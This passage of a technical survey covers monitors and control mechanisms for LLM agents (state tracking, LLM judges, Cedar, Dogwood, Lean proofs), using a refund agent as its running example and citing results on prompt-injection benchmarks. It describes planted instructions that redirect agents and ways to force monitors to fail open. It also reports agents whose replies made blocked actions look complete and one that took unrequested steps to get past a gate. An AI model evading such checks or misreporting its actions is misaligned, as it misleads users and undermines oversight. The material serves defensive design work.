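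The same applies to any fact the agent could misreport. For example, Agent-C's `action_confirmed` tool records the customer's consent based only on the agent's report. A safer monitor takes facts only from the output of trusted tools. That output can also be wrong, so the shop needs a second source to check it against, such as the payment company's list of refunds.

The lost confirmation is easier to handle because the monitor can detect that the total is uncertain. After a $100 refund times out, the session total is either $0 or $100. The monitor can track both possibilities and permit only refunds that would be allowed if the total were $100. The agent shouldn't just repeat the refund, because the first may have gone through. If the shop attaches a unique number to each refund, the payment company can recognize a repeated request and return the original result. AID-Guard also returns the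 earlier result for an exact repeat, and it refuses a different request that reuses the same authorization.

### When the model has no entry for the event

Rechecking the rule's condition works only for conditions that somebody wrote down. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their written conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expires or a new job that starts to depend on a file just before the agent deletes it. The check let all five through every time. A shield has the same weakness when the environment behaves in a way that its abstraction doesn't cover.

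The version check did better here, stopping three of the five changes. Those three edited the record being checked, and the version check blocks after any edit, even one nobody foresaw. The other two edited different tables and got past both checks. The shop could combine the two methods by rechecking the condition and also pausing the refund if anything in the order has changed except fields known to be harmless, such as notes. A card reversal would then stop the refund even without a rule about reversals, provided it appears in the order record and not only in the bank's system.

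Adding the missing condition may not be enough. In the file example, Zheng and colleagues added a check for jobs that depend on the file. The deletion still went wrong if a job was registering its dependence at the same moment, because the database ran the check on slightly older data. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

### "Forbidden" and "not yet established"

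A monitor that can only allow or block gives the same answer to a refund that breaks a rule and to one for which a fact is missing. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, use three verdicts instead:

- **Forbidden:** the action goes beyond what the user's request and the agent's permissions allow.
- **Waiting:** the action is within those limits, but the monitor has no verified record of a fact that it requires.
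- **Ready:** the monitor has verified every required fact.

SecureGARD's model lists which facts each type of action requires, which it makes true or false, and which it can reveal. If the refund agent proposes a refund before the identity check, the monitor returns the verdict "waiting" and stores the proposed refund, noting which fact is missing. The agent can then propose an action to establish that fact, and that action goes through the same checks. If the identity check succeeds, the monitor records the result and evaluates the refund again, since another rule may still forbid it.

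In an example from the paper, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email planted by an attacker gives a false address for her and claims that somebody has already verified it. SecureGARD doesn't treat the claim as a fact, so the agent can't send the file yet. The agent looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, and the verdict on the original action changes to "forbidden".

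The formula for "waiting" treats an unknown fact the same as one known to be false. An order lacks the required status whether the database lists it as "processed" or there is no reading for it. Another lookup might supply a missing reading, but it won't make a processed order arrive. SecureGARD limits the number of attempts, so the agent at least doesn't retry forever.

Agents completed more tasks when they could look up missing information. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, removing this ability lowered the share of completed tasks by 8.3 percentage points without attacks and 9.8 points with attacks, but didn't change the share of successful attacks. The full system completed 58.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.4% for an unprotected agent, and reduced the share of successful attacks from 27.3% to 0%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools, it reduced task completion much more,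 from 46.7% to 20.0%.

The verdicts provide only part of the protection. SecureGARD also cleans the tool outputs before the agent reads them. It altered at least one output in 421 of 477 attacked runs, while the monitor rejected or delayed an action that served the attack in only 13. In 26 runs such an action went ahead, though none of them achieved the attacker's goal.

### Blocking or allowing when the monitor can't decide

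Sometimes the agent can't check the true state, or has no time to. The monitor can then block the action (fail closed) or allow it (fail open). The better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop $100, and wrongly delaying a legitimate one costs $5 in an employee's time. If *p* is the probability that the refund is forbidden, allowing it costs 100*p* dollars on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − *p*). Allowing is cheaper only if *p* is below about 5%. If the mistake could instead be a document leak costing $100,000, the limit falls to about 0.005%, and few monitors can estimate a probability that small.

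Failing open is more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because attackers can cause the failure. If the monitor allows refunds whenever the order lookup times out, an attacker can overload the lookup service and then request refunds. If the monitor fails closed, the same attack delays everybody's refunds, but the shop can pay them later. Santos-Grueiro's system fails closed when an approval is missing, and he accepts that an outage of the approval service may stop legitimate actions.

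Blocking an action can also be unsafe. The operations that Zheng and colleagues tested include replacing a stolen password and disabling a former employee's account. If the monitor blocks these because it can't confirm a detail, the thief or the former employee keeps access. The designer has to choose the default for such actions case by case.

Most refunds can wait, so the monitor could also hold the request and ask an employee. This works if it happens rarely, but Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that frequent requests for approval cause approval fatigue. If employees approve everything without looking, the effect is the same as if the monitor failed open. The shop can keep the number of requests down by asking only after an automatic lookup has failed, and it can show the employee which fact is missing.

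## Can a language model keep track of the state by itself?

A state model includes only the facts that someone defined an entry for, so it misses the bank reversal, which the three refund rules don't mention. If the customer writes, "My bank has already returned the money, but I'd like the refund as well", a language model reading the conversation could recognize the double payment without a rule for it. The shop might therefore replace the explicit state model with a language-model judge that assesses whether each refund is acceptable.

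### The case for a judge

The conversation includes every tool call and its output, so it already contains the information needed for rules A (identity) and C (the $500 session total). Because a judge can find it there, nobody has to choose which events to record or define how they change a counter. This removes some sources of error. For example, if a developer renames the refund tool's amount field, a Dogwood rule may stop adding up refunds, but a language model will probably understand the new name.

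A judge can also apply rules that nobody has formalized. "Don't refund an item that the customer admits to having damaged" is hard to write as a condition on tool calls, but a judge can apply it by reading what the customer wrote. A judge might catch harms that exist only in the content of an action, which Tether can't detect from system calls.

The shop can also improve the judge just by replacing it with a stronger model and keeping the same written rules, whereas the refund counter stays the same until somebody edits it.

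### Google's semantic governance policies

Google offers companies a judge of this kind under the name semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Overview*, a gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model before the agent can act on it. If the response contains a tool call, the gateway sends the call to the judge along with the user's request, the conversation history, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call fits the request and complies with the rules. If the call fails either check, the agent receives a denial with an explanation instead of the call.

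The Help Net Security article *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The team's only rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until the earnings release. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. The rule doesn't cover deletion, but the judge denies the delete call because the user never asked for it. A rule-based monitor would need a separate rule to block it.

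The judge reads the rules as written, without a program translating them into a formal language. Several of Google's sample rules depend on state. One is "Allow shipping requests only for addresses that have been previously validated", which resembles rule A. Another, in Google Cloud's advice on writing rules, limits account credits to $50 per interaction. If an agent can give several credits in one interaction, this limit works like rule C. The judge doesn't receive a running total, so it has to find the earlier credits in the conversation and add them up.

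The same page shows what can go wrong when the conversation serves as the state. A rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The judge denies the first attempt because the conversation contains no approval. The user then writes that her manager has approved the campaign, and the judge allows it. Google Cloud presents this as the correct result, but the user's statement is the judge's only evidence of the approval. Relying on such a statement may be acceptable when it comes from an employee whom the company can hold responsible, but it would not be under rule A, because an impostor could write that another employee had already verified him.

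According to Help Net Security, Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat warned that the judge's verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. She recommended testing rules without enforcement first and keeping other controls in place. She also advised companies to put any facts that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, in the agent's instructions. This works for a date that is fixed for the quarter. But an order's status can change during the conversation, so a program would have to look it up and update the instructions before each decision. That program would be maintaining a state model for the judge to read. Without the current status, the judge has the indistinguishability problem, because the conversation looks the same whether or not the order has arrived.

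Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* includes a sample log entry for an approved refund. The check used 1,859 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Of these, 43 were output and none were "thinking" tokens, the written reasoning that some models produce before answering. Whether a model reasons in writing affects how well it tracks state.

### What a model can compute in one pass

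Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text in parallel. A conversation with 10,000 events therefore passes through the same number of layers as one with ten, even though later events may depend on earlier ones.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this restricts what a transformer can compute before it produces its next token. With realistic assumptions about numerical precision, it can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, even if the circuit grows wider with the input. (The class of problems that such circuits can solve is called TC⁰.)

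Keeping track of five shuffled cups appears to be beyond this limit. The cups have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with one state for each order can solve the problem by updating its state after each swap. Most computer scientists believe that no circuit of fixed depth can solve it for every number of swaps, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, no transformer can solve it either, unless it writes down intermediate results.

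State-space models, an alternative to transformers, carry a summary of the text forward from one token to the next. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that common designs still have the same limit as transformers. Their updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, which makes training fast but also keeps the models within TC⁰.

This limit doesn't affect rules A and C, because a circuit of fixed depth can find one successful check in the history, as rule A requires, and add up some numbers, as rule C requires. A harder case is a command-line agent that repeatedly swaps the names of five files, one of them confidential. Finding the confidential file afterwards is equivalent to the cup problem, whereas Tether's labels would only need one update per command.

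Written reasoning relaxes the limit because the model receives its own output as new input. It can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it only has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a later paper that, under a mild assumption about its design, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. Written steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically.

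The theorems leave open what models learn in practice. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied this in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, using models trained to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned one of two methods. In the first, they combined neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps would take about ten rounds. In the second, they first worked out whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then combined swaps to find the right order among the rest. Models that learned the first method tended to do better on longer sequences.

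A model with enough layers can therefore track state accurately up to some length without writing anything down. But two models that do equally well on short sequences may use different methods, and as the sequences get longer, one may fail much sooner than the other.

### A test of four ways to use the state

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured how well agents follow state-dependent rules when given different amounts of help. It tested agents that carry out tasks rather than separate judges, but an agent that works from the transcript has to extract the same facts as a judge would.

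In each run, an agent manages a purchasing project with 5 to 18 steps, such as choosing a vendor and placing an order. Its instructions list the steps and which others each one requires. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asks for steps out of order and changes the plan midway, cancelling one step and altering what others require. The agent must carry out each permitted step exactly once. The user also sets traps:

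- two requests for steps whose prerequisites are incomplete,
- two new requests for steps that the agent has already finished, without an order to redo them, and
- one question about the cancelled step.

The user also gives one real order to redo a finished step, which the agent must follow. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and the number of the current request. A program checks these lines, and one mistake fails the whole run.

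Zhang and colleagues compared four arrangements:

1. **Transcript.** The agent has only its instructions and the conversation.
2. **Checklist.** Each user message ends with an accurate list of which steps are done, ready, blocked or cancelled.
3. **Instruction.** A program adds one line to each request, for example that the step is already done and the agent should not repeat it. The agent can ignore the line.
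4. **Gate.** The agent gets the same line, and the program also rejects any step that the state forbids.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs, with 128 runs for each figure. In the "15, dense" projects, steps have more prerequisites.

| Model | Steps | Transcript | Checklist | Instruction | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 10 | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15, dense | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
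| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15, dense | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B with written reasoning | 10 | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| Qwen3-235B with written reasoning | 15, dense | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |

The scores in the transcript column are low partly because a single mistake fails the whole run. In the ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B without written reasoning handled 91% of the scored turns correctly, but each run had 16 of these turns. If mistakes were independent, only about 22% of runs (0.91¹⁶) would have had none. In fact, 38% had none, so mistakes tended to occur in the same runs.

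Scores obtained with the gate are weak evidence of the agents' ability, because a trivial program that attempted every requested step succeeded in 99% of runs with the same gate.

Some of the failures may also be harmless. Agents sometimes declined a step but quoted its code and request number in the refusal, which the main scoring counts as carrying out the step. With more lenient scoring, Qwen3-235B without written reasoning succeeded in 50% and 66% of runs from the transcript and 79% and 77% with the checklist. The gate stayed at 98%, but it was no longer significantly better than the instruction in statistical tests.

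### Why an accurate checklist wasn't enough

To find out why agents repeated finished steps, Zhang and colleagues replayed those moments with small changes. Given the transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of replies. Most of these replies noted that the prerequisites were complete but didn't mention that the step itself was done. Adding the checklist to the request reduced the rate to 10%, and an instruction not to repeat the step reduced it to 1%.

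The agent seemed to use its own earlier confirmation as its record. When the researchers deleted that confirmation from the conversation, the rate rose to 79%. This is a concern for long conversations, which systems often shorten by removing or summarizing old messages. In a related test, agents succeeded in at most 2% of runs when they got the plan, the last two exchanges and a few retrieved passages instead of the transcript.

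The smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, repeated the step in 47% of replies, often right after writing that the step was already done. When it had to call a tool instead of writing a line of text, the rate fell to 2%. Its scores in the table therefore exaggerate how often it would repeat a real action.

Agents did better when they kept their own record. In one variant, Qwen3-235B updated a list of finished and cancelled steps in its replies, and the system showed it the list again on each turn. It succeeded in 70% of the ten-step runs and 79% of the dense ones. These rates were higher than with the accurate checklist, even though nobody checked the model's list. This fits the theory that writing down the state helps, but the advantage was less clear with the lenient scoring.

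### The best result without a state model

The strongest evidence for relying on the model comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable model in the study. Working from only the transcript, it succeeded in all 32 runs when it used written reasoning and the instructions said that each step should happen only once. Without that rule, it succeeded in 16 of the same 32 runs. Without written reasoning, it succeeded in 11 with the rule and 4 without it.

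Qwen3-235B showed the same pattern. When it reasoned in writing and worked from the transcript, it succeeded 28% to 29% of the time without the rule and 63% to 80% with it. Many failures that look like poor memory may therefore happen because the company never wrote down a rule. A gate would avoid this problem only because its designer had to decide what happens when a user asks for a finished step again.

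A perfect score in 32 runs doesn't rule out a true failure rate of about 10%. The scripted user was cooperative and never tried to deceive the agent, but a customer who wants a forbidden refund might. Since every conversation had 44 turns, the study doesn't show how accuracy changes as conversations get longer. Larger projects were no harder for Qwen3-235B without written reasoning, which succeeded in 34% to 50% of transcript runs at every size from 5 to 18 steps.

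The language-model judges in the VIGIL and ContrAgent evaluations did much worse than DeepSeek did here. Both evaluations used other models and tasks, so a stronger judge that writes out its reasoning might close much of the gap.

### When a gate helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison with real tools. Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 34% with the transcript to 62% with the checklist, 96% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. For Qwen3.6-35B, the instruction and the gate both reached 88%. When the user asked for a blocked step, this agent sometimes carried out the missing prerequisites without being asked and then took the step. The gate allowed each action because the state permitted it by then, just as an airline rule might allow a cancellation after the agent has upgraded the ticket. A stricter gate that also rejected steps the user hadn't requested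 raised the rate to 96%.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. Showing the agent the state without enforcing anything raised it to 52%, so most of the gain may come from the information rather than the enforcement. The gate made no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted anything the gate could catch.

The gate lowered the agent's score on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices when it is time to do something it was asked to do earlier. A record of past actions cannot determine this, so the gate relied on a language model's interpretation of the situation. In each run, the gate rejected about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices, 17 of which were correct. The agent scored 55% with the gate, 63% with the transcript alone, and 72% with the checklist.

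Blocking can also mislead the user. In the purchasing test, the gate reported rejections to Qwen3.6-35B only on the next turn, and the model's replies made 70 of its 86 rejected actions look complete. A refund agent that worked this way would tell customers that their money was coming after their refunds had been blocked. When the gate reported the rejection before the model replied, none of the replies made a rejected action look complete.

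Even with its extra model calls, the gate used no more tokens than the transcript alone. Agents wrote shorter replies when they had clear instructions, which also shortened the conversation they had to reread. The checklist used 34% to 58% more tokens than the transcript alone.

### When a model supplies the facts and a rule decides

The gate in this study combines the agent's own language model with ordinary code. The language model turns the written plan into a state model at the start and updates the state model when the plan changes. On each turn, it identifies which step the user means. The code records completed steps and decides what to allow. It always makes the same decision given the same facts, so nearly all of the gate's own errors come from errors in the facts it receives.

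Some errors are in the state model. Across 1,280 runs with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed to carry out a permitted step 68 times. In 35 of those cases, the gate had wrongly marked the step as blocked, for example because a cancelled step was still on its list of prerequisites. The language model read the initial plan almost perfectly but made more mistakes with later changes. Qwen3.6-35B correctly recorded a dropped prerequisite only 68% of the time.

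Errors in a stored state can affect every later decision. When Zhang and colleagues inserted errors into the gate's state, the success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, and to 41% with 1.9. Wrongly marking a step as done was the most damaging error. All 12 runs in which it was the only error failed, usually because the agent obeyed the instruction not to do the step.

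Errors can also arise when the model identifies which step a request refers to. In the main test, it almost always identified the right step because the user's wording closely followed the plan. When another model rephrased the requests, accuracy fell only to about 98%, but the gate's success rate fell from 100% to 78% and the instruction's from 92% to 58%. Most of the mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the original model confused with a similar step. When the agent had only the transcript, it understood the phrase and its success rate didn't fall, so the hybrid had replaced a correct reading with a wrong one.

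The shop can avoid most such errors in its refund agent by using ordinary code instead of a model wherever code can read the state. The identity tool returns whether the check succeeded, the database returns the order's status, and the refund call contains the amount. A model is useful for facts that exist only in conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to an exchange. Agent-C relied on the agent's own report of this, but a separate model could read the customer's message and record "yes", "no" or "unclear". The shop could then measure how often that entry is wrong, and the agent could ask again if the answer is unclear.

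The shop can also use fixed rules and a judge together. In *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, Google says that fixed rules and a language model both check commands before its assistant Gemini runs them. Separate fixed rules limit which web addresses Gemini can contact because, as Google acknowledges, no detector catches every planted instruction.

If either check can block an action, a false positive from either one blocks a legitimate run. Tether and Auto Mode with the same policy would together have blocked between 4.7% and 8.2% of legitimate runs, depending on how many runs both blocked. In return, the judge can stop the refund that the bank has already paid, which the three rules would allow. But the judge should not be able to override a block from the rules. Then, if a customer gets the judge to approve a $600 refund, the counter still blocks it.

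## How are the rules and the state model written and checked?

If somebody writes a limit into the refund counter that isn't the one the shop wanted, the monitor will enforce the wrong limit every time.

### A precise rule can still be wrong

Suppose the shop's manager writes, "The agent may refund up to $500." Rule C turns this into a limit per session, but she may have meant $500 per customer per day, or $500 per customer in total. If a customer receives $500 in one chat on Monday and asks for another $100 later, the verdict depends on the reading:

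| The $500 limit covers | Another $100, in a second chat on Monday | Another $100, in a chat on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| One session | allow | allow |
| One customer's refunds in a day | block | allow |
| All of one customer's refunds | block | block |

Even "a day" has two meanings. If the customer receives the $500 at 11 p.m. on Monday, a limit per calendar day allows another $500 at 1 a.m. on Tuesday, but a limit per 24 hours does not.

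The rule must also specify whether a failed refund counts. Suppose the agent refunds $300, the payment company rejects a second refund of $150, and the agent then proposes a refund of $200. If the failed refund counts, the total is $650 and the monitor blocks the $200 refund. Otherwise the total is exactly $500 and the monitor allows it.

A programmer who copies an existing rule may settle such questions without noticing. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, a guide to Dogwood, includes a spending limit of 3,000 on transfers. If the shop changed only the tool's name and the amount, the copy would differ from rule C in three ways:

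- It adds up authorized requests, so it would count the refund that the payment company rejected.
- It blocks a transfer that makes the total reach the limit, whereas rule C allows a total of exactly $500.
- It covers only the last five minutes, so the agent could refund $499 every five minutes.

Other rules in the guide are just as easy to get wrong. One requires two approvals, but it counts events rather than people, so one manager could satisfy it by approving twice. Another makes the agent wait a minute after each completed transfer. If that rule matched requests instead of completed transfers, each new request would match itself, and the rule would forbid transfers permanently.

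### Three kinds of error

A monitor can allow a refund that the shop didn't want for three reasons:

- **The rule misstates the intention.** The manager meant $500 per customer, but the rule limits each session.
- **The state model misstates the world.** The total is $0 although the payment company has paid out $100.
- **The monitor misapplies the rule.** Because of a bug, it compares $500 with the total before the refund instead of the total after it. At $450, it therefore allows another $100.

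The rule and the monitor's program are both formal objects, so one can prove that the monitor applies the rule correctly, meaning that for every possible history the program gives the verdict the rule prescribes.

A proof about the program can't rule out a false record, because it assumes the recorded total is correct. A proof also can't show that a rule matches what the manager intends if she hasn't written that intention down. She can write part of it down, for example "no customer ever receives more than $500", and a program could then show that rule C doesn't guarantee this. But she has to think of the requirement first, and she could also state it wrongly.

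Programs can find some mistakes without knowing the intention, such as a rule that never permits anything or two rules that contradict each other.

### Choosing a notation

Choosing a notation means trading off what it can express, how easily people can write it, and what a program can prove about it. Cedar was designed without memory so that a program can compare any two policies. A general programming language can express all three refund rules, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they permit the same actions.

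A proof assistant such as Lean is another compromise. People use it to write programs and state theorems about them, and it checks every proof mechanically. Somebody still has to find the proofs, although software can help.

| Notation | Refund rules it can express | Ease of writing | Provable properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-drawn automaton | A; C with an added counter | Easy for a few states, error-prone for many | Whether a violation is reachable, if the number of states is finite |
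| Request-by-request rules (Cedar) | None, unless the request carries the state | Closest to plain English | Whether two policies permit the same requests, or a rule never applies |
| Temporal rules (Dogwood, Agentproof) | A; C in Dogwood only | Short, but the author must choose the right events and time window | Agentproof can search a workflow for violations; Cedar's analysis doesn't cover Dogwood's temporal conditions |
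| Rules with data queries (Agent-C) | A and B; C if a function returns the total | Also requires code for each query | Whether a call satisfies the rules, assuming the queries return correct answers |
| Program in a proof assistant (Lean) | A, B and C | Requires a specialist | Any property for which somebody finds a proof |

The shop can use more than one notation. It could use Cedar, where analysis is automatic, to write a ban on deleting the customer table, and a more expressive notation only for rules that need one.

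### Drafting rules from plain language

Language models can write rules in any of these notations, which makes ease of writing less important and checking more important. Since March 2026, AWS has offered a service that converts rules described in English to Cedar, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The service then checks the draft against the tool definitions and flags policies that are invalid, too permissive or too restrictive. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an extension of the service to rules that depend on the order of calls and on cumulative effects, as rules A and C do.

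According to the documentation, policies must be "clear and unambiguous". The manager's sentence about $500 is ambiguous, so a formally valid draft could give it any of the three readings. AWS's announcement includes no figures on how often the drafts match what their authors meant.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tested a similar process in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. One model drafts Cedar rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the written policy. Cedar's tools reject drafts that contain syntax errors, contradictions or rules with no effect. A language-model judge then compares the draft with the original text, and the first model revises it.

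The test used an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Other researchers had written the policy with a model's help and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed runs made under those 23 rules and found that their own draft rules would have blocked 167 of 300 runs on ordinary tasks and 42 of 49 on adversarial ones. They take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones.

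However, the agent tried to change a record in 86 of the ordinary runs, and the drafted rules blocked 85 of them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is and get confirmation before changing anything. The blocks may be correct under the policy, since the benchmark's tasks weren't designed around it. But a single rule against changing records would have blocked almost the same number, and the test didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Some of the rules also came from the other researchers' code rather than the written policy, so the block rates don't measure only how well the rules were drafted from the policy.

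### Reviewing the meaning before writing the policy

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that AWS's service and the pipeline from Mondl and colleagues check drafts for general faults but don't check them against a reviewed statement of each requirement. The paper's system, AutoCedar, produces such a statement before a model writes the policy.

In their example, a musician shares an album online. Band members may download tracks, and so may the producer, but nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar works in five steps:

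1. A model proposes a vocabulary, for example that each track has an album, each album has a band, and each band has members.
2. For each sentence that states a requirement, the model proposes a short formal condition and records which actions it applies to.
3. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece.
4. AutoCedar combines the approved pieces into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is a limit outside which the policy must deny everything.
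5. A model writes the policy, and Cedar's analysis compares it with every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, usually with an example of a request that gets the wrong verdict. By default it has 20 attempts.

To demonstrate the last step, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy. The analysis found that the policy now wrongly allowed a request by the producer to download an embargoed track.

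Reviewing the vocabulary matters because every later check relies on it. If the vocabulary only gave each user a role such as "band member", without recording which band, a member of any band could download the album. The floors and ceilings would contain the same mistake, so the policy would still pass the checks.

Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar, running on GPT-6-Luna, with GPT-6-Luna writing policies directly. They tested both on 200 constructed cases with a known correct policy and on 316 requests based on requirements documents for course registration, conference management and healthcare.

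| Measure | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that permit exactly the right requests, of 200 | 132 (66%) | 178 (89%) |
| Requests that the drafted vocabulary can express, of 316 | 253 (80%) | 270 (85%) |
| Requests decided correctly, of 316 | 109 (34%) | 268 (85%) |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from the healthcare document, where direct generation produced such broad actions that it decided only 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly. On the other two documents, it decided 58 of 64 correctly.

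AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and each one passed all its checks, but 19 were wrong. The errors were all in the floors and ceilings, so Cedar's analysis had correctly proved that these policies met the wrong requirements. In 17 of the 19, a floor required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied.

These results may be better than a company would get, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications and made them more explicit than real documents. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers. A person might catch mistakes that a model misses, or might approve dozens of small conditions without reading them closely.

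AutoCedar writes policies in Cedar, which can't keep a running total, so another component would have to supply the total for rule C. AutoCedar's special check for this kind of limit confirms only that the condition names a counter and a threshold. The reviewer has to determine whether the counter covers a session or a customer.

### AWS Greenlight

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes Greenlight, an AWS service that drafts, analyzes and enforces rules for agents. AWS released a preview on 1 December 2026. Agents start with no access to tools or websites, and a team chooses which connections to allow. A language model drafts the rules from materials the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls.

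Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which applies formal logic, to flag conflicting rules and find ways for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Approved rules run outside the agent's software, in either AWS's gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval.

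AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the launch that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. This is an overstatement, because the logic applies to the formal rules, and the language model that drafts those rules from English can misread the English. Garman's other claim, that an agent can't break a specified rule, is more plausible if every call passes through the monitor and the monitor has correct information.

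AWS also presents proof as a replacement for repeated testing, according to Wheatley (2026) in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. A proof can replace tests of whether the monitor follows a rule, but the company still has to find out whether the rule suits its business. Greenlight's replay of recorded calls is one way to test this.

The replay is better at exposing rules that are too strict than rules that are too lenient. If a draft of rule C blocked refunds of exactly $500, those refunds would appear in the list of blocked calls, and the manager could object. If the draft set the limit per session when she wanted it per customer, the refund in Monday's second chat would be missing from the list, and she would notice only if she was looking for it.

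To explain why companies need the service, Garman said that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake. (If mistakes are independent, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.) But Greenlight can prevent only the mistakes that break a rule. It would not stop an agent from refunding the wrong one of a customer's two delivered orders, because that refund obeys all three refund rules.

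People who know the business still have to supply the rules. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers need the partners' help and knowledge of each industry. At the launch, companies such as Delta Air Lines and the mortgage-software firm LoanLogics described plans for Greenlight but no results.

### Proving that the monitor applies its rules

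Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address misapplied rules in *LEANGUARD*. The rules and decision program of their monitor, LeanGuard, are written in Lean. Rules can refer to facts from the application's database, and can use "previous", "once" and "since" to refer to past events. Whoever writes a rule can restrict each of these terms to a time window, or to events that concern the same customer, conversation or order.

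Sankar and colleagues define what the rules mean separately from the program that evaluates them, then prove that the two agree for every possible history. Rule A shows how such a proof can work. The phrase "once verified" means that the history contains a successful identity check. A program can test this by looking at the newest event. It returns "true" if that event is a successful check and otherwise repeats the test on the rest of the history. If no events are left, it returns "false".

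The program correctly returns "false" for an empty history. Suppose it is also correct for every history of *n* events. A history of *n* + 1 events contains a successful check exactly when the last event is one or the first *n* events contain one, which is what the program tests. It is therefore correct for *n* + 1 events and, by induction, for histories of any length.

The proof is easy for this rule, but time windows and missing data make bugs more likely. Suppose the shop allows refunds unless an order is under fraud review, and the review status is missing from the database. A program might treat the missing status as "not under review" and allow the refund. LeanGuard distinguishes missing data from "false" and blocks the call, and its proof covers this behaviour. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so they add no work to individual calls.

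LeanGuard also addresses one of the questions about rule C. It records each approved call before the tool runs and keeps counting the call against any quota if the outcome remains unknown. A refund whose confirmation was lost would therefore stay in the total.

The guarantee assumes that every important call passes through LeanGuard and that the software connecting it to the database supplies correct facts. It also assumes that the rules match the written policies. An AI model drafted the rules from those policies, and Sankar and colleagues corrected them by hand. They acknowledge that the proofs can't catch errors introduced in this process. The final version has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean.

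LeanGuard was tested with five Qwen models on τ²-bench and DTap. DTap measures how often attackers can make an agent do something harmful, either by instructing it directly or by planting instructions in data it reads. In the "LeanGuard" column, agents received an explanation whenever LeanGuard blocked an action.

| Measure | No monitor | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 |
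| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

On τ²-bench, the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant. Without explanations, the completion rate fell significantly, from 72.7% to 68.9%. As with Agent-C, the absence of forbidden calls shows only that the monitor enforced its own rules.

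In the DTap tests, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them, so most ordinary tasks that needed a change failed (last row), along with most attacks. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the agents still completed about 75% of ordinary tasks. LeanGuard checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from giving harmful answers. In customer service and travel, attacks that work through the agent's answer still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared with 41.0% without a monitor.

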